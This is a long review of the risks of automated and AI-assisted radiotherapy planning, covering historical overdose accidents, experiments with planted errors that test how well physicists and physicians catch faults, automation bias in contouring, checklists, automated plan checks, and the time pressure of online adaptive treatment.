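The contour check had the worst results. The researchers had deleted ten slices from the outline of a cervical cancer target, and none of the physicists in the final round noticed. Several said that outlining was not part of their job and that they did not feel comfortable questioning the software or the physician. They treated the step as a way to move the case forward. An earlier round had also exposed a bug in the software's report, which was supposed to warn about edited outlines but showed no edits even though slices were missing.

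A team at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium analysed the risks of a deep-learning planner for breast cancer before putting it into clinical use (Vandewinckele, Benazzouz and colleagues, 2024, *Pro-active risk analysis of an in-house developed deep learning based autoplanning tool*). The model predicts the leaf positions and machine output directly, and the ordinary optimiser then refines them. The team identified 39 failure modes and classed 33 as acceptable, five as tolerable and one as not acceptable.

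Four of the six problems that needed attention involved settings that the dosimetrist had to enter by hand after importing the model's plan. The hospital expected to use the tool for only about 30 patients a year, so staff would have little chance to form the habit of entering them. For three of these settings, the team proposed a pop-up reminder, which they estimated would cut lapses from more than 2% of cases to less than 0.1%. That estimate seems optimistic because people can click the reminder away, though the team expected a lapse to cause only a minor dose error.

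One of the six was a poor prediction by the model itself for an unusual patient. The sixth involved the surrounding software, which removes the patient's identity before sending the scan to a cloud server and restores it afterwards. A bug could attach one patient's beam settings to another's name. The team considered this very unlikely, but serious and hard to notice. They proposed comparing time stamps to flag a possible mix-up, but still did not class the remaining risk as acceptable.

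In all these studies, the experts worried more about how people would use the software than about the software failing. However, Kisling's and Vandewinckele's teams included developers of the tools they were scoring, who may underestimate how often their own software fails.

### Errors that keep coming up

An automated planner can make an excellent plan from the wrong instructions. Someone may leave the default prescription in place, select the wrong lymph nodes or start the wrong protocol. In manual planning, a dosimetrist may question the dose while working on the case. Kisling and colleagues warn that automation removes people who might have caught an error just by taking part. The European centres thought assigning a patient to the wrong protocol would be rare and fairly easy to detect, but gave it some of their highest severity scores.

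Patients may also differ from those the planner was built for. The Leuven model learned from 101 plans for cancer of the right breast, and the team expected poor predictions for patients with unusually large breasts or after a change of CT scanner. For the cervical planner, an artificial hip could distort the automatic outlines of the pelvic bones. The teams in the European study rated poor performance on unfamiliar cases as the riskiest cause of failure, and noted that non-standard cases, such as patients who have had radiotherapy before, are common.

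To help identify unusual patients, Vandewinckele and colleagues proposed an automatic report that compares each patient's organ sizes, tissue densities and position with the range in the training data. The dosimetrist still has to read the report, and a patient can be unusual in a way it does not measure.

A plan may also meet all its goals and still be poor, like the one a fixed ranking gave the second two-beam patient. A faulty outline can hide a worse problem, because the software calculates target coverage from that outline. If the outline covers only 30 of the 40 slices that contain the tumour, the software reports coverage for those 30. The figure may be close to perfect while a quarter of the tumour gets too little dose, and someone who checks only the table of dose limits will approve the plan.

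De Kerf and colleagues are most concerned about medium-sized errors, because large errors are easy to see and very small ones do little harm. The review has to catch these medium-sized errors, which can be hard to recognise even after treatment. For the hypothetical tumour introduced at the start, giving 54 Gy instead of 60 Gy would cause about six more recurrences in every 100 patients, but each would look like a recurrence that can happen after correct treatment. A clinic would have to compare its results over many patients to suspect a fault.

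Staff at the European centres also feared that people would lose the skills they need for the review. An oncologist who has outlined hundreds of prostates by hand knows where the lower end is hard to see, but one who has only approved a program's outlines may not. Similarly, someone who has spent an hour trying to lower the dose to a parotid gland has a sense of what is achievable, which a reviewer needs in order to recognise a plan that meets its limits but could be much better. This is a forecast from experienced staff, and the study did not measure anyone's skills over time. It is plausible, though, and a clinic would have trouble noticing the loss because the people losing the skill are the ones who judge the plans.

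Finally, automation can repeat one fault in many patients. A tired planner's mistakes vary from case to case, but software with a wrong setting makes the same mistake every time. De Kerf and colleagues single out hard-to-detect software errors for this reason. Risk scores don't capture this well because they describe the average chance of a failure per case. A fault that affects 1% of patients at random gets the same occurrence score as one that affects nobody for years and then everyone for a month, although the second would injure many people before anyone could react.

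The International Commission on Radiological Protection's *Preventing Accidental Exposures from New External Beam Radiation Therapy Technologies* (2009) describes a real case of this kind. In April 2006 a hospital physicist measured the very small beams of a new radiosurgery machine with a detector that was too large for them. The wrong measurements went into the planning system's data, and the error affected 145 patients over the following year. In most cases the effect was small, but the largest overdose was around 200%, and some patients received more than their healthy tissue could tolerate. The manufacturer found the error while comparing data files from different European hospitals. Reviewing the patients' plans one by one would not have revealed the error, because the software calculated every dose map from the same wrong data.

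### Three accidents from before AI planning

The best-documented overdoses linked to planning software happened between 2004 and 2006. The software involved calculated doses, stored settings and passed them on, but it did not learn from past plans or choose trade-offs by itself.

Between 5 and 31 January 2006, 15-year-old Lisa Norris received far more radiation than intended during radiotherapy for a brain tumour at the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow, according to the Scottish Executive's *Unintended overexposure of patient Lisa Norris during radiotherapy treatment* (2006). The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory puts the excess at 58%.

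In one teenager's treatment, the planning software calculated the machine output for the full dose of each session. The paper form called for the output per gray, which staff would then scale up to the session's dose. The planner copied the software's figure onto the form, so staff scaled up a number that already covered the full dose. Reuters' *Paperwork error led to teen's radiation overdose* quotes the investigation as calling this "a single erroneous entry". Senior staff who checked the plan did not notice it.

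The entry was only part of the explanation. PSNet's *Unintended Exposure of Patient Lisa Norris During Radiotherapy Treatment* (2010), a summary by a US patient safety service, lists inexperience, gaps in supervision, ineffective double-checks, and training and documents that had not kept up with changes to the system. A colleague noticed the error when the same planner repeated it for another patient. Norris died that October, aged 16. In the Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment* (2016), a report on a different accident, the Scottish inspector wrote that she died of her tumour, although her death is sometimes blamed on the overdose.

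**Épinal, 2004–05.** In May 2004 a hospital in eastern France switched from metal wedges to "dynamic" wedges for prostate cancer radiotherapy. Both weaken one side of the beam to protect nearby organs, but a dynamic wedge does this with a moving part of the machine. Because metal absorbs radiation, a beam with a metal wedge needs a higher machine output to deliver the same dose, so staff had to select the new wedge type in the planning software. For some patients they left the old type selected, and the machine delivered the higher output without a metal wedge to absorb part of it, giving those patients too much radiation.

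According to the official investigation, Wack and Lalande's *Enquête sur l'accident de radiothérapie d'Epinal* (2007), the department gave two operators one demonstration each, and one of the demonstrations was wrong. The two then taught five colleagues, who repeated the mistake. There was no suitable manual in French. According to ICRP, the software's display was in English, and the box for the new wedges was labelled only "EW". *L'éthique médicale en question au procès des surirradiés d'Épinal*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reports that Wack described the accident at the trial as the story of a box that nobody had ticked.

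The department had two checks that could have caught the error, an independent calculation of the machine output and a measurement of the dose on the patient during treatment. It dropped both because they had to be adapted to work with dynamic wedges. Its only medical physicist also covered another clinic.

The overdoses continued until August 2005 and affected 23 men according to the investigators, or 24 according to a later history by ASN, the French nuclear safety authority. All of them were injured, and at least ten had severe complications, including intense pain and bleeding that needed repeated transfusions. Four died between September 2005 and September 2006, one of them from an unrelated cause.

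The first symptoms appeared in January 2005, but other doctors saw them because the department did not call patients back after treatment. Wack and Lalande also found a high rate of bowel injury among men unaffected by this error, with 21 cases among 70 patients treated in 2004. The hospital's radiation oncologists regarded these injuries as normal complications, but they had no reliable figures for how often such injuries normally occur.

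In New York in 2005, a physician asked for a revised plan for a man partway through treatment for tongue cancer. The computer crashed while the physicist was saving the new plan, and the instructions for the beam-shaping leaves were lost. The rest of the plan still went to the machine, which delivered about 39 Gy over three sessions with the leaves wide open.

Staff assumed that any plan that reached the machine was complete. The therapists did not notice that the screen at the controls showed the leaves open. The hospital should have tested the revised plan on a measuring device before the first of these sessions, but did so only after the third. The test immediately revealed the fault. ICRP warns that normal backups may not help when a computer crashes while saving or transferring data, and recommends checking the data afterwards. It adds that, for some complex treatments, testing the plan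 on a measuring device may be the only major safeguard.

### What the accidents have in common with automated planning

A modern planning system would probably have prevented the error in Glasgow, because it sends its settings to the treatment machine without anyone copying them by hand. Kisling and colleagues describe the reduction in transcription errors as one of the main benefits of automation. An automatic comparison of the planned leaf positions with those on the machine could have stopped the treatment in New York.

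Épinal is harder to dismiss because a clinic that automates planning could easily make a similar mistake. The hospital introduced a better technique, found that its old checks no longer worked with it, and carried on without them. If nobody draws the outlines by hand, the clinic loses the unwritten check that came from a person going through every slice, and has to replace it deliberately. In Nealon and colleagues' test, the developers had put a contour check into the workflow, but the physicists did not consider it their responsibility.

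Staff are also less able to catch errors by checking whether a plan looks plausible. ICRP points out that with two to four simple beams, an experienced person could look at the machine output and calculate whether it was right to within a few per cent. Nobody can do that for a beam that changes shape at 180 positions, so clinics have to rely on independent software and measurements. These test whether the machine will deliver the planned dose, but not whether the plan covers the right tissue or makes a sensible compromise. An automated plan with a badly drawn target could pass every such test, so the accidents are a poor guide to that kind of failure.

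Incident reports are also only a partial guide. In a study that Nealon and colleagues cite, Weintraub and colleagues examined reported safety events in radiotherapy and concluded that automation can improve the work but requires more attentiveness from its users. It is hard to estimate from such reports how often automated planning fails, because many events go unreported and reports seldom include the number of plans that went well. In Britain, reporting radiotherapy errors to the national learning system was voluntary in 2022, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Safer RT e Bulletin issue 7*.

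Very serious overdoses seem to be rare. The Scottish inspector's investigation of one at Edinburgh in 2015 was the first such investigation he had been asked to make in about ten years. But people can only report events they recognise. Staff would report a plan aimed at the wrong part of the body if they discovered it, but they have no obvious reason to report one that stayed within every limit while giving the rectum 5 Gy more than necessary.

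## Can reviewers catch errors in an automated plan, and what helps them?

Incident reports leave out errors that nobody noticed, so researchers measure how well review works by planting errors in plans and counting how many reviewers find. Their results for ordinary planning give a baseline for the few experiments on automated plans.

### How many errors reviewers catch in ordinary plans

In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness* (2018), Gopan, Smith and colleagues built six mock patient charts containing 17 errors, which they chose from incident reports for their frequency and severity. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would before a real treatment. They detected the errors 67% of the time, and the true rate is probably between 58% and 75%.

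The detection rate depended heavily on the type of error. The physicists caught 92% of mismatches between the planned and prescribed dose, which a reviewer can see by comparing two numbers, and 38% of isocentres misplaced in the planning system. Nobody noticed when a plan used the wrong CT scan, but so few reviews included this error that the true detection rate could be as high as 39%.

Physicists may catch fewer errors in their everyday work. In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) examined three years of potentially serious near misses at one institution. Of the 125 errors that went through physics review and could have been caught there, physicists caught 47 (38%). Staff may not report an error that a physicist finds and fixes at once, which would make the review look less effective than it is. But the reports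 also leave out errors that nobody found, which has the opposite effect.

Physicians also miss many errors. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) inserted plans with simulated errors into chart rounds, the meetings where radiation oncologists review one another's plans. Baroudi and colleagues report that the physicians missed 45% of the errors and that the time spent on each plan may have affected the result. *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions* (2025) reports an average of about 2.7 minutes per plan in such meetings.

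No clinic relies on a single review. In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)* (2012), Ford, Terezakis and colleagues analysed incidents that staff at two academic clinics had reported, including 292 that could have been severe. For each incident, they judged which of 15 common checks could have detected it. The physicist's plan review could have detected 63%, and no other single check reached 50%. Seven checks together could have detected 97%, an often-cited figure, and adding more did not help.

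This figure estimates the share of errors that the checks could have stopped if everyone had noticed every detectable error, though later papers sometimes quote it as the share that the checks did stop. In the near misses that Gopan and colleagues studied, physicists caught well under half of the errors they could have detected.

### Why several checks can miss the same error

Suppose three people check a plan and each catches 60% of errors. If their misses are independent, 6.4% of errors (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) get past all three.

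But some errors are harder for every reviewer to see. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer catches 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall. But all three miss 0.1% of the obvious errors and 34.3% of the subtle ones, or 17.2% of all errors, nearly three times as many as before. In the worst case, all three miss the same 40%, and the second and third reviews catch no additional errors.

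Shared assumptions can let an error pass several reviewers. If someone enters the wrong margin into an automated planner, the software draws the planning target volume too small, and every later target coverage figure is calculated for that volume. The physician may assume that the software applied the clinic's usual margin, the physicist that the physician has approved the target, and the therapists that both have checked it. Measuring the plan on the machine wouldn't reveal this mistake, and Ford and colleagues found that such measurements added little to the other checks for the incidents they studied.

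### Wrong prescriptions and margins in automated plans

In a September 2026 study, Court and colleagues tested whether reviewers catch errors in automated plans. They used the prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant to make plans for 20 prostate patients. Ten were typical cases, and ten had difficult anatomy, so that the reviewers would have other things to find. Five plans had wrong inputs. Three of these used a 3 mm margin in every direction, although the planning directive requires 4 mm towards the back and 6 mm elsewhere around the prostate. One prescribed 66 Gy to the prostate instead of 60 Gy, and one had both errors.

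Five physicists from one hospital, with three months to ten years of experience, reviewed the plans in their usual planning system. They had the directive but not the request form with the wrong entries, because Court and colleagues assumed that reviewers often don't look at such documents. They were told to assume that a physician had already reviewed each plan, and the instructions did not mention margins.

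The physicists did fairly well on prescriptions. Four of the five caught the wrong prescription among the first ten plans, and three did so among the second ten. Nobody questioned a correct prescription. Court and colleagues give the overall detection rate as 80%, but these counts come to seven out of ten, or 70%. Their text mentions two wrong prescriptions in the second group, while their list of cases shows one. Both rates are close to the baseline for ordinary plans.

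The results for margins were much worse. Two physicists never commented on margins and so missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but they also flagged many plans whose margins were correct. Their specificity, which is the share of correct plans that a reviewer leaves alone, was 63%, 31% and 13%:

| | Wrong margins caught | Correct margins flagged as wrong | Specificity | False alarms per real error, if 1 plan in 100 is wrong |
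|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist 1 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 63% | 37 |
| Physicist 2 | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 31% | 68 |
| Physicist 3 | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 13% | 86 |
| Physicists 4 and 5 | 0 of 4 | none | not meaningful | none |

Catching every error is weak evidence of skill when a reviewer flags nearly every plan. Physicist 3 flagged 18 of the 20 plans, and someone who picked 18 at random would include all four wrong ones 63% of the time. For physicist 2, who flagged 15, the chance is 28%. For physicist 1 it is about 4%, so only that physicist's result gives much evidence of an ability to tell wrong margins from right ones.

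If one plan in 100 has a wrong margin, physicist 1 would flag that plan along with about 37 of the 99 correct ones, and physicist 3 would flag it along with about 86 (last column of the table). A colleague would have to check each flag, and would probably stop taking them seriously after a few weeks of false alarms. A reviewer needs a specificity of 99% to raise only one false alarm per real error.

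One in 100 may also be too high a rate for wrong margins. *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions* cites two studies of prescription errors, one that found 12 errors in 5,635 treatments and another that found 7 in 1,262. If wrong margins are equally rare, there will be roughly two to five times as many false alarms for each real error.

The physicists understandably found the task hard. Two measured the margin with the on-screen ruler, which is awkward because a margin extends in three dimensions and some structures are small. The third recreated the margin in the planning system and compared the outlines, but different programs expand an outline in slightly different ways, so a correct margin may not match exactly.

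One of the two aids Court and colleagues tested was a label showing whether each target's margin was standard. In the second group of ten plans, every target name ended in "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin". The two physicists who had ignored margins continued to do so. The other three passed 11 of 24 correct plans in this group, compared with 6 of 24 in the first, which may reflect a slight benefit of the labels or a difference between the cases. Court and colleagues conclude that the labels did not help, possibly because reviewers do not expect to find margin information in a target's name.

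The other aid was an extra outline 5 mm outside the clinical target volume, which the physicists used for comparison when they reviewed the first ten plans again. It did not improve specificity either. The 5 mm distance may partly explain this, because neither margin around the prostate matches it. A correct margin differs by 1 mm and the wrong one by 2 mm. One physicist who had ignored margins began flagging them in this round, after learning that they were an issue.

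Each plan met its coverage goals for the volume the software had used, but that volume had the wrong margins. When Court and colleagues recalculated coverage for the volume the directive requires, the median D98% fell from 59.0 to 56.2 Gy for the prostate, below the required 57 Gy, and from 44.9 to 41.8 Gy for the pelvic nodes, below the required 44.65 Gy. The shortfall is in the margin, so the prostate still gets its full dose when it lies where the plan expects, but it may get less when it has moved by more than 3 mm. De Kerf and colleagues worried about medium-sized errors of this sort.

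The test included only five reviewers from one hospital and five faulty plans, and a physicist who had the request form might have done better. Physicians and therapists took no part. Court and colleagues argue that more testing would be unlikely to change the conclusion, since the result was negative. That seems right for margins, which two reviewers did not check and two others could barely judge correctly, but the detection rate for prescriptions is much less certain.

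### Do checklists help?

A checklist might at least get every reviewer to look at the margin. Nealon, Court and colleagues wrote one for plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant and tested it twice (*Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy*, 2022).

In the first experiment, eight physicists each reviewed ten automated plans for cervical, breast and head and neck cases. Five of the ten plans contained an error, such as treating the wrong side. The physicists found 27 of 40 errors (68%), almost the same rate as in the mock charts for ordinary plans. After a two-week break, they reviewed ten more plans with a 90-item checklist and found 35 of 40 errors (88%). Detection rose from 25% to 75% for plans whose overall dose was too high or too low, and from 50% to 100% for plans whose target coverage did not match the prescription.

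All eight used the checklist in the second round, when they already had practice with these plans and this kind of test. Some of the improvement may come from that practice.

Most of the physicists found 90 items too many, so the researchers cut the list to 18 by removing what a standard review already covers. They then randomly assigned 14 senior trainees to work with or without the short list. Those with it found 21 of 30 errors (70%), compared with 21 of 40 (53%) for those without it. A difference this large could fairly easily arise by chance (p = 0.08).

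This comparison may be biased because some trainees with the checklist dropped out, leaving six to compare with eight who worked without it, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious. The paper also gives the average without the checklist as 2.9 errors per person, but 21 errors among eight people average 2.6. If 2.9 is right, the difference between the groups is smaller.

Together, the experiments make it likely that a checklist helps reviewers catch errors, by about 15 to 20 percentage points. Neither reports how often reviewers flagged a correct plan, so the effect on false alarms is unknown. A checklist also can't supply a skill the reviewer lacks. When the target coverage did not match the prescription, none of the trainees without the checklist noticed, and only one of the six with it did. A "check the margin" item would have prompted all five physicists in the 2026 study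 to look at the margin, but measuring it would have been just as hard.

### Do reviewers trust the software too much?

In a talk described in *Automation in the radiotherapy workflow* (McEntee, 2023), Elizabeth Covington, a physicist at the University of Michigan, distinguished complacency from automation bias. Complacency means not supervising the software carefully enough. Automation bias means favouring an automated result over contradictory information, even when that information is correct. A complacent reviewer might approve a plan without scrolling through the slices. A reviewer with automation bias might scroll through them and see that the outline seems to miss part of the tumour, but leave it alone because the software drew it.

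The most careful test in radiotherapy concerns contouring. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, used images from ten treatment sessions for bladder cancer. Three methods transferred the target outline from an earlier image to a later one, and 13 physicians corrected the results in random order without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers focused on short stretches of the outline where two of the methods disagreed by more than 5 mm, and worked out the correct position from nearby landmarks such as bone.

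When each physician corrected both a better and a worse outline of the same stretch, the one that started out worse was still worse after correction in 151 of 169 comparisons (89%). The physicians usually made larger changes to the worse outline, so they were not simply accepting what they saw, but on average about 70% of the original error remained. The best physician left 43% of it, and the least effective left all of it. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience did somewhat better.

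The starting outline clearly influenced the result, since the same physician corrected both versions of the same case. It is less clear whether this was automation bias, because the edge of a target can be hard to see on the images that treatment machines take, and a physician who can't see it has no good reason to move the line. Nobody drew the target from scratch, so the experiment does not show how far off the physicians would have been without a suggestion.

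Guberina and colleagues also combined all 13 corrected outlines into a consensus, which still contained about 62% of the original error. Shared assumptions were again the problem. The 13 reviewers had all started from the same wrong outline, and together they did hardly better than one reviewer.

In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two experienced oncologists outlined prostates by hand and, two months later, corrected a commercial program's outlines for the same patients. The oncologists agreed more with each other when correcting the program's outlines, with overlap rising from 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. But their overlap with a reference outline drawn by a panel of three specialists fell, from 0.85 to 0.81 for one oncologist and from 0.83 to 0.80 for the other. The program's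 uncorrected outlines scored 0.74 against the reference. For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clearer edges, the corrected outlines were about as accurate as the manual ones or slightly better.

A hospital that measured only agreement would have concluded that the program had improved its target outlines. Arjmandi and colleagues note that the oncologists may have deliberately decided that the program's outline was good enough and not worth another ten minutes. They can't distinguish this from bias with their data. That decision would be defensible in some cases, because when the researchers made new plans for the different outlines, all of them met the hospital's criteria, although those criteria were calculated on whichever outline the plan had used.

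Both experiments are about outlines, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on the dose compromise. Researchers could give physicians plans that spare the rectum too little or too much and see whether the physicians correct them less than they should. The effect may well be stronger for dose plans, since a physician can compare an outline with the scan but has nothing to compare a dose distribution with. Clinicians' preferences about target coverage also shifted when Kyroudi and colleagues changed only how they presented the options.

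Reviewers' confidence ratings are unlikely to reveal missed errors. In the 2023 hazard test by Nealon and colleagues, the therapist who approved every faulty scan and a trainee who missed half of the errors both rated their confidence at 5 out of 5.

### Keeping wrong values out of the planner

It makes sense to prevent errors that reviewers don't reliably catch. After the 2026 study, Court and colleagues discussed remedies with the participants and ranked them by likely effectiveness, with default margins first. A clinic would enter its margins once, and the software would fill them in for each patient. The developers are adding this feature to the Radiation Planning Assistant, but nobody has yet measured how many errors it prevents.

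The argument for defaults is still strong, at least for margins. The directive gives every prostate patient the same margin, so there is rarely a reason to type one in. A clinic would have to check the stored values very carefully, because a mistake in them would affect every patient. Defaults are riskier for prescriptions, which vary more. Kisling and colleagues feared that a physician might forget to change the default dose.

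The next proposal is an alert that appears when a user changes a default margin, warning that later reviewers will find a mistake hard to catch. The user can then correct the entry immediately. The evidence for alerts comes mostly from other parts of medicine. In one simulation, for example, better-designed alerts reduced prescribing errors. People get used to alerts and dismiss them, but this one would appear only for unusual entries. User training and warnings in manuals ranked last among the proposals. That fits the checklist study, in which only 60% of the physicists and 29% of the trainees went through all the training material they received.

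A clinic can also pause after contouring so that a person can approve the targets and margins before the software plans the dose. The best argument for this comes from ordinary peer review. *Chasing Zero Harm in Radiation Oncology* describes a review of 11 publications covering 11,491 cases, in which colleagues asked for changes in about 11%. Most changes were minor, but changes to the target outline were the most common major ones, at 45%. Such errors can be hard to see in a finished plan, and finding them earlier also avoids replanning.

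A pause helps only if the person given the task can do it and thinks it is their job. In the 2023 hazard test, the pause worked for the trainee oncologists with the rearranged request form but not for the physicists who had to approve contours. Nealon and colleagues concluded that the physicists' step should not count as a check on contours, and left that check to the radiation oncologist. Nobody has compared the same reviewers with and without a pause, so the only support for pausing is reasoning and these small tests.

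### Software that checks the plan

Automated plan checks have the longest record in everyday use. A program compares the plan's settings with a list of rules. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist* (Xia, LaHurd and colleagues, 2020) describes a program at the Cleveland Clinic that started with 15 rules in 2015 and later had 27, as staff added a rule whenever they discovered a new kind of error. It checks, for example, that all beams aim at the same point, that the machine can deliver the leaf movements, and that the table won't collide with the rotating machine. Planners can run it at any time and have to run it before they finish.

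Therapists found errors in 3.4% of new plans before the plan-checking program was introduced and 1.5% afterwards. The share with serious errors or near misses fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. The hospital was also standardising its documents and using checklists during these years, and the error rate had already dropped from 3.8% to 3.1% before the program started. Therapists might also have found fewer errors because they looked less closely once they knew that software had checked the plan. Even so, a drop of this size in serious errors over several years is better evidence than there is for any other remedy discussed here.

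At Maastro, a radiotherapy centre in Maastricht, a similar script found errors in 33% of 1,228 plans, and staff corrected them before approval. *Implementing an Automated Plan Check in a High-Volume Radiotherapy Department* (Schouenberg, van Elmpt and colleagues, 2026) does not report how many of these errors would have mattered to a patient. Therapists estimated that the script saved 27% of their checking time. They used it for only 37% of plans at first, but for more than 90% after the department built it into the normal workflow and removed the manual checks it duplicated. Some therapists then started using it, up to ten times a week, on kinds of treatment it had not been approved for, without knowing that this was unsafe. Reviewers can thus become complacent about the automated check as well as the plan. Further training stopped the unapproved use.

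Such programs can only apply rules that someone has written down. In a 2016 study, Gopan and colleagues estimated that software could have detected 29% of the physics-review errors at their institution and 64% of those in an international database. Many of the Cleveland rules catch mistakes people make when setting up beams by hand, so those rules matter less when software sets up the beams. Automated planning needs different rules about the patient, the targets and the prescription.

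A margin check should be easy to write. The software would expand the clinical target volume by the directive's margin and measure the distance between the result and the outline in the plan. Programs usually agree to within about 1 mm, and the wrong margin in the 2026 study was 3 mm too small in most directions, so a tolerance between those values should catch the error with few false alarms. Court and colleagues recommend such a tool but did not test one. The check has to take the margin from the directive, not the request form, because otherwise it would confirm the wrong entry on the form.

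### A second opinion on the compromise

Dose prediction might show a reviewer whether a plan that meets every limit could have been much better, something that rules can't show. Gronberg, Beadle and colleagues, in *Deep Learning–Based Dose Prediction for Automated, Individualized Quality Assurance*, trained a model on good head and neck plans and used it to review 14 plans that people had made. The model flagged an organ when it predicted that the dose could be at least 2 Gy lower, or the irradiated volume at least 3% lower. Three specialists reviewed the same plans and marked the organs they thought could get less dose.

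The three specialists marked 47 organs in total, but 83% of these came from only one of the three. One specialist marked 38, another 9 and the third 6. The model flagged 63 organs, including 30 of the 47. Because the specialists agreed so little, it is unclear whether the other 33 flags were false alarms or chances for improvement that the specialists had missed. In one plan, the spinal cord received a maximum of 41.4 Gy, while the model predicted 28.7 Gy. That difference is worth a planner's attention regardless of what the specialists thought.

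The model performed worst where its training plans were weakest. It predicted a mean dose to the oesophagus that was on average 5.3 Gy higher than in the plans under review, so it would rarely show that a plan could spare the oesophagus more. Its training plans came from an automated method based on RapidPlan, which the Radiation Planning Assistant also uses for head and neck cancer. If a hospital used the model to check the Assistant's plans, the model would tend to miss weaknesses that the two systems share. A model trained on another hospital's manual plans would be more independent. No dose prediction would reveal a wrong margin, because the model takes the target outline as given.

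A predicted dose map can also show the reviewer an alternative. In one case, the plan protected the brainstem very strictly, and the prediction showed that relaxing this would spare more of the mouth. None of the three specialists had marked the mouth in that plan. Software that computes several Pareto-optimal plans could show alternatives more reliably, because the optimiser has already found those plans, while a predicted dose may not be achievable. This would address the weakness of ranked lists, which show the physician only one plan. No study has measured whether reviewers make better decisions this way. It would also take time. Physicians in the study by Müller and colleagues needed 10 minutes or more to explore the options for each patient.

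### Practising on planted errors and counting corrections

A physicist may check many plans before meeting a serious error, which makes it hard to stay alert or to learn what such errors look like. *AAPM WGPE report 394* (Johnson, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), written for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, therefore recommends practising on plans with planted errors. Johnson, Schubert and colleagues had already tried this with more than 100 people, as they describe in *Experience and Survey Results From a National Hands-On Workshop* (2022). The share of people who detected an error ranged from 21% to 92%, depending on the error. Of the 53 who gave feedback, nearly all thought the cases were an effective training tool, but nobody tested whether they caught more errors afterwards. The developers of the Radiation Planning Assistant intend to use planted errors as an entrance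 test, and users who miss any will get more training before they can use the system.

Hospitals can also track how much reviewers change the software's outlines. In *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues compared the software's outlines of healthy organs with the final ones for more than 400 patients at a cancer centre in Cyprus. They used a similarity score in which 1 means no change. For 13 of 14 structures, staff made fewer changes in daily work than when the centre first tested the software. After the researchers showed staff these results, one radiographer's average score fell from 0.95 to 0.66 within ten days.

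The response is striking, but it comes from one person over ten days, and more editing isn't necessarily better. Someone who knows that a colleague is counting may change outlines that were fine. The centre's figures again cover only contouring.

Tracking would be less informative for whole plans, where real errors should be rare. If one plan in 100 contains an error and an attentive physicist catches 60% of errors, that physicist will find about three in 500 plans, with about a 5% chance of finding none. A department would therefore need hundreds of plans per person to distinguish an attentive physicist from one who approves everything, and even then a low count might only mean that the software had made few errors. Planting occasional errors in routine review, as Talcott and colleagues did in chart rounds, would give an answer sooner, provided that someone removes each faulty plan before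 it can reach a patient.

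## What changes when a plan must be approved with the patient on the treatment table?

In ordinary planning, a reviewer who doubts an outline can ask a colleague and return to the plan the next day. In online adaptive radiotherapy, the patient is already in position, and staff have perhaps ten minutes to correct the outlines, choose a plan and check it. They repeat this at every fraction, so a patient with 20 fractions needs 20 approvals instead of one.

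### One session, step by step

Kalinauskaite, Künzel and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Workflow for Cone Beam Computed Tomography-Based Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy*, timed 613 fractions for 34 men with prostate cancer at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The hospital used Ethos, a Varian system that combines a treatment machine, a scanner and planning software.

Therapists first position the man and take a cone-beam CT, a scan that the treatment machine makes by rotating around him. Software outlines the organs that most affect the target's shape and position, such as the bladder and rectum, and a therapist corrects the outlines. The software then uses them to work out where the target now lies, and a radiation oncologist reviews the result.

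The software then produces two plans. The scheduled plan is the original one, shifted to line up with today's target and recalculated on today's anatomy. The adapted plan is newly optimised for today's outlines. Staff pick one, a second program recalculates its dose as a check, and another scan shows whether anything has moved in the meantime. An oncologist and a physicist approve the plan before the beam goes on.

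| Step | Median time |
|---|---|
| Correcting the organ outlines | 3 minutes |
| Reviewing the target | 3 minutes |
| Calculating and choosing the plan | 6 minutes |
| Second scan, dose check and delivery | 6 minutes |
| Whole session, including positioning and first scan | 24 minutes |

Online adaptive sessions at other clinics take 15 to 70 minutes, compared with 10 to 15 for a conventional session, according to Shepherd, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *Online adaptive radiotherapy*. The slowest sessions tend to be on an MR-linac, a treatment machine with a built-in MRI scanner. Liang, Aliotta and colleagues (2025) report in *Risk analysis of the Unity 1.5T MR‐Linac adapt‐to‐shape workflow* that full replanning on this machine requires a 60 to 90 minute appointment.

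### Why delay does harm

The bladder fills and gas moves through the rectum while staff work on the new plan, so it starts going out of date as soon as the first scan ends. In data from Berlin, each extra minute between the first and second scans multiplied the odds of a visible change in the target region by about 1.1, which compounds to about 2.6 over ten minutes.

Contouring took 5.6 minutes longer when an outline needed major changes than when it needed none. At the Berlin rate, that delay raises the odds of visible movement by about 70%. Careful correction at the treatment table can therefore make the outline less accurate by the time the beam goes on, whereas in an ordinary clinic it only takes more time.

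Most of the movement is small. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) found that the second scan led to an average shift of 2.0 mm over 270 sessions in Würzburg. Sometimes the movement is too large to correct with a shift. *Clinical Practice-Based Failure Modes and Root Cause Analysis* (Zheng, Cummings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 1,000 pelvic sessions for 50 patients at the University of Rochester. Staff abandoned four sessions because rectal gas had deformed the target by the second scan, and two because the patient could no longer hold his bladder.

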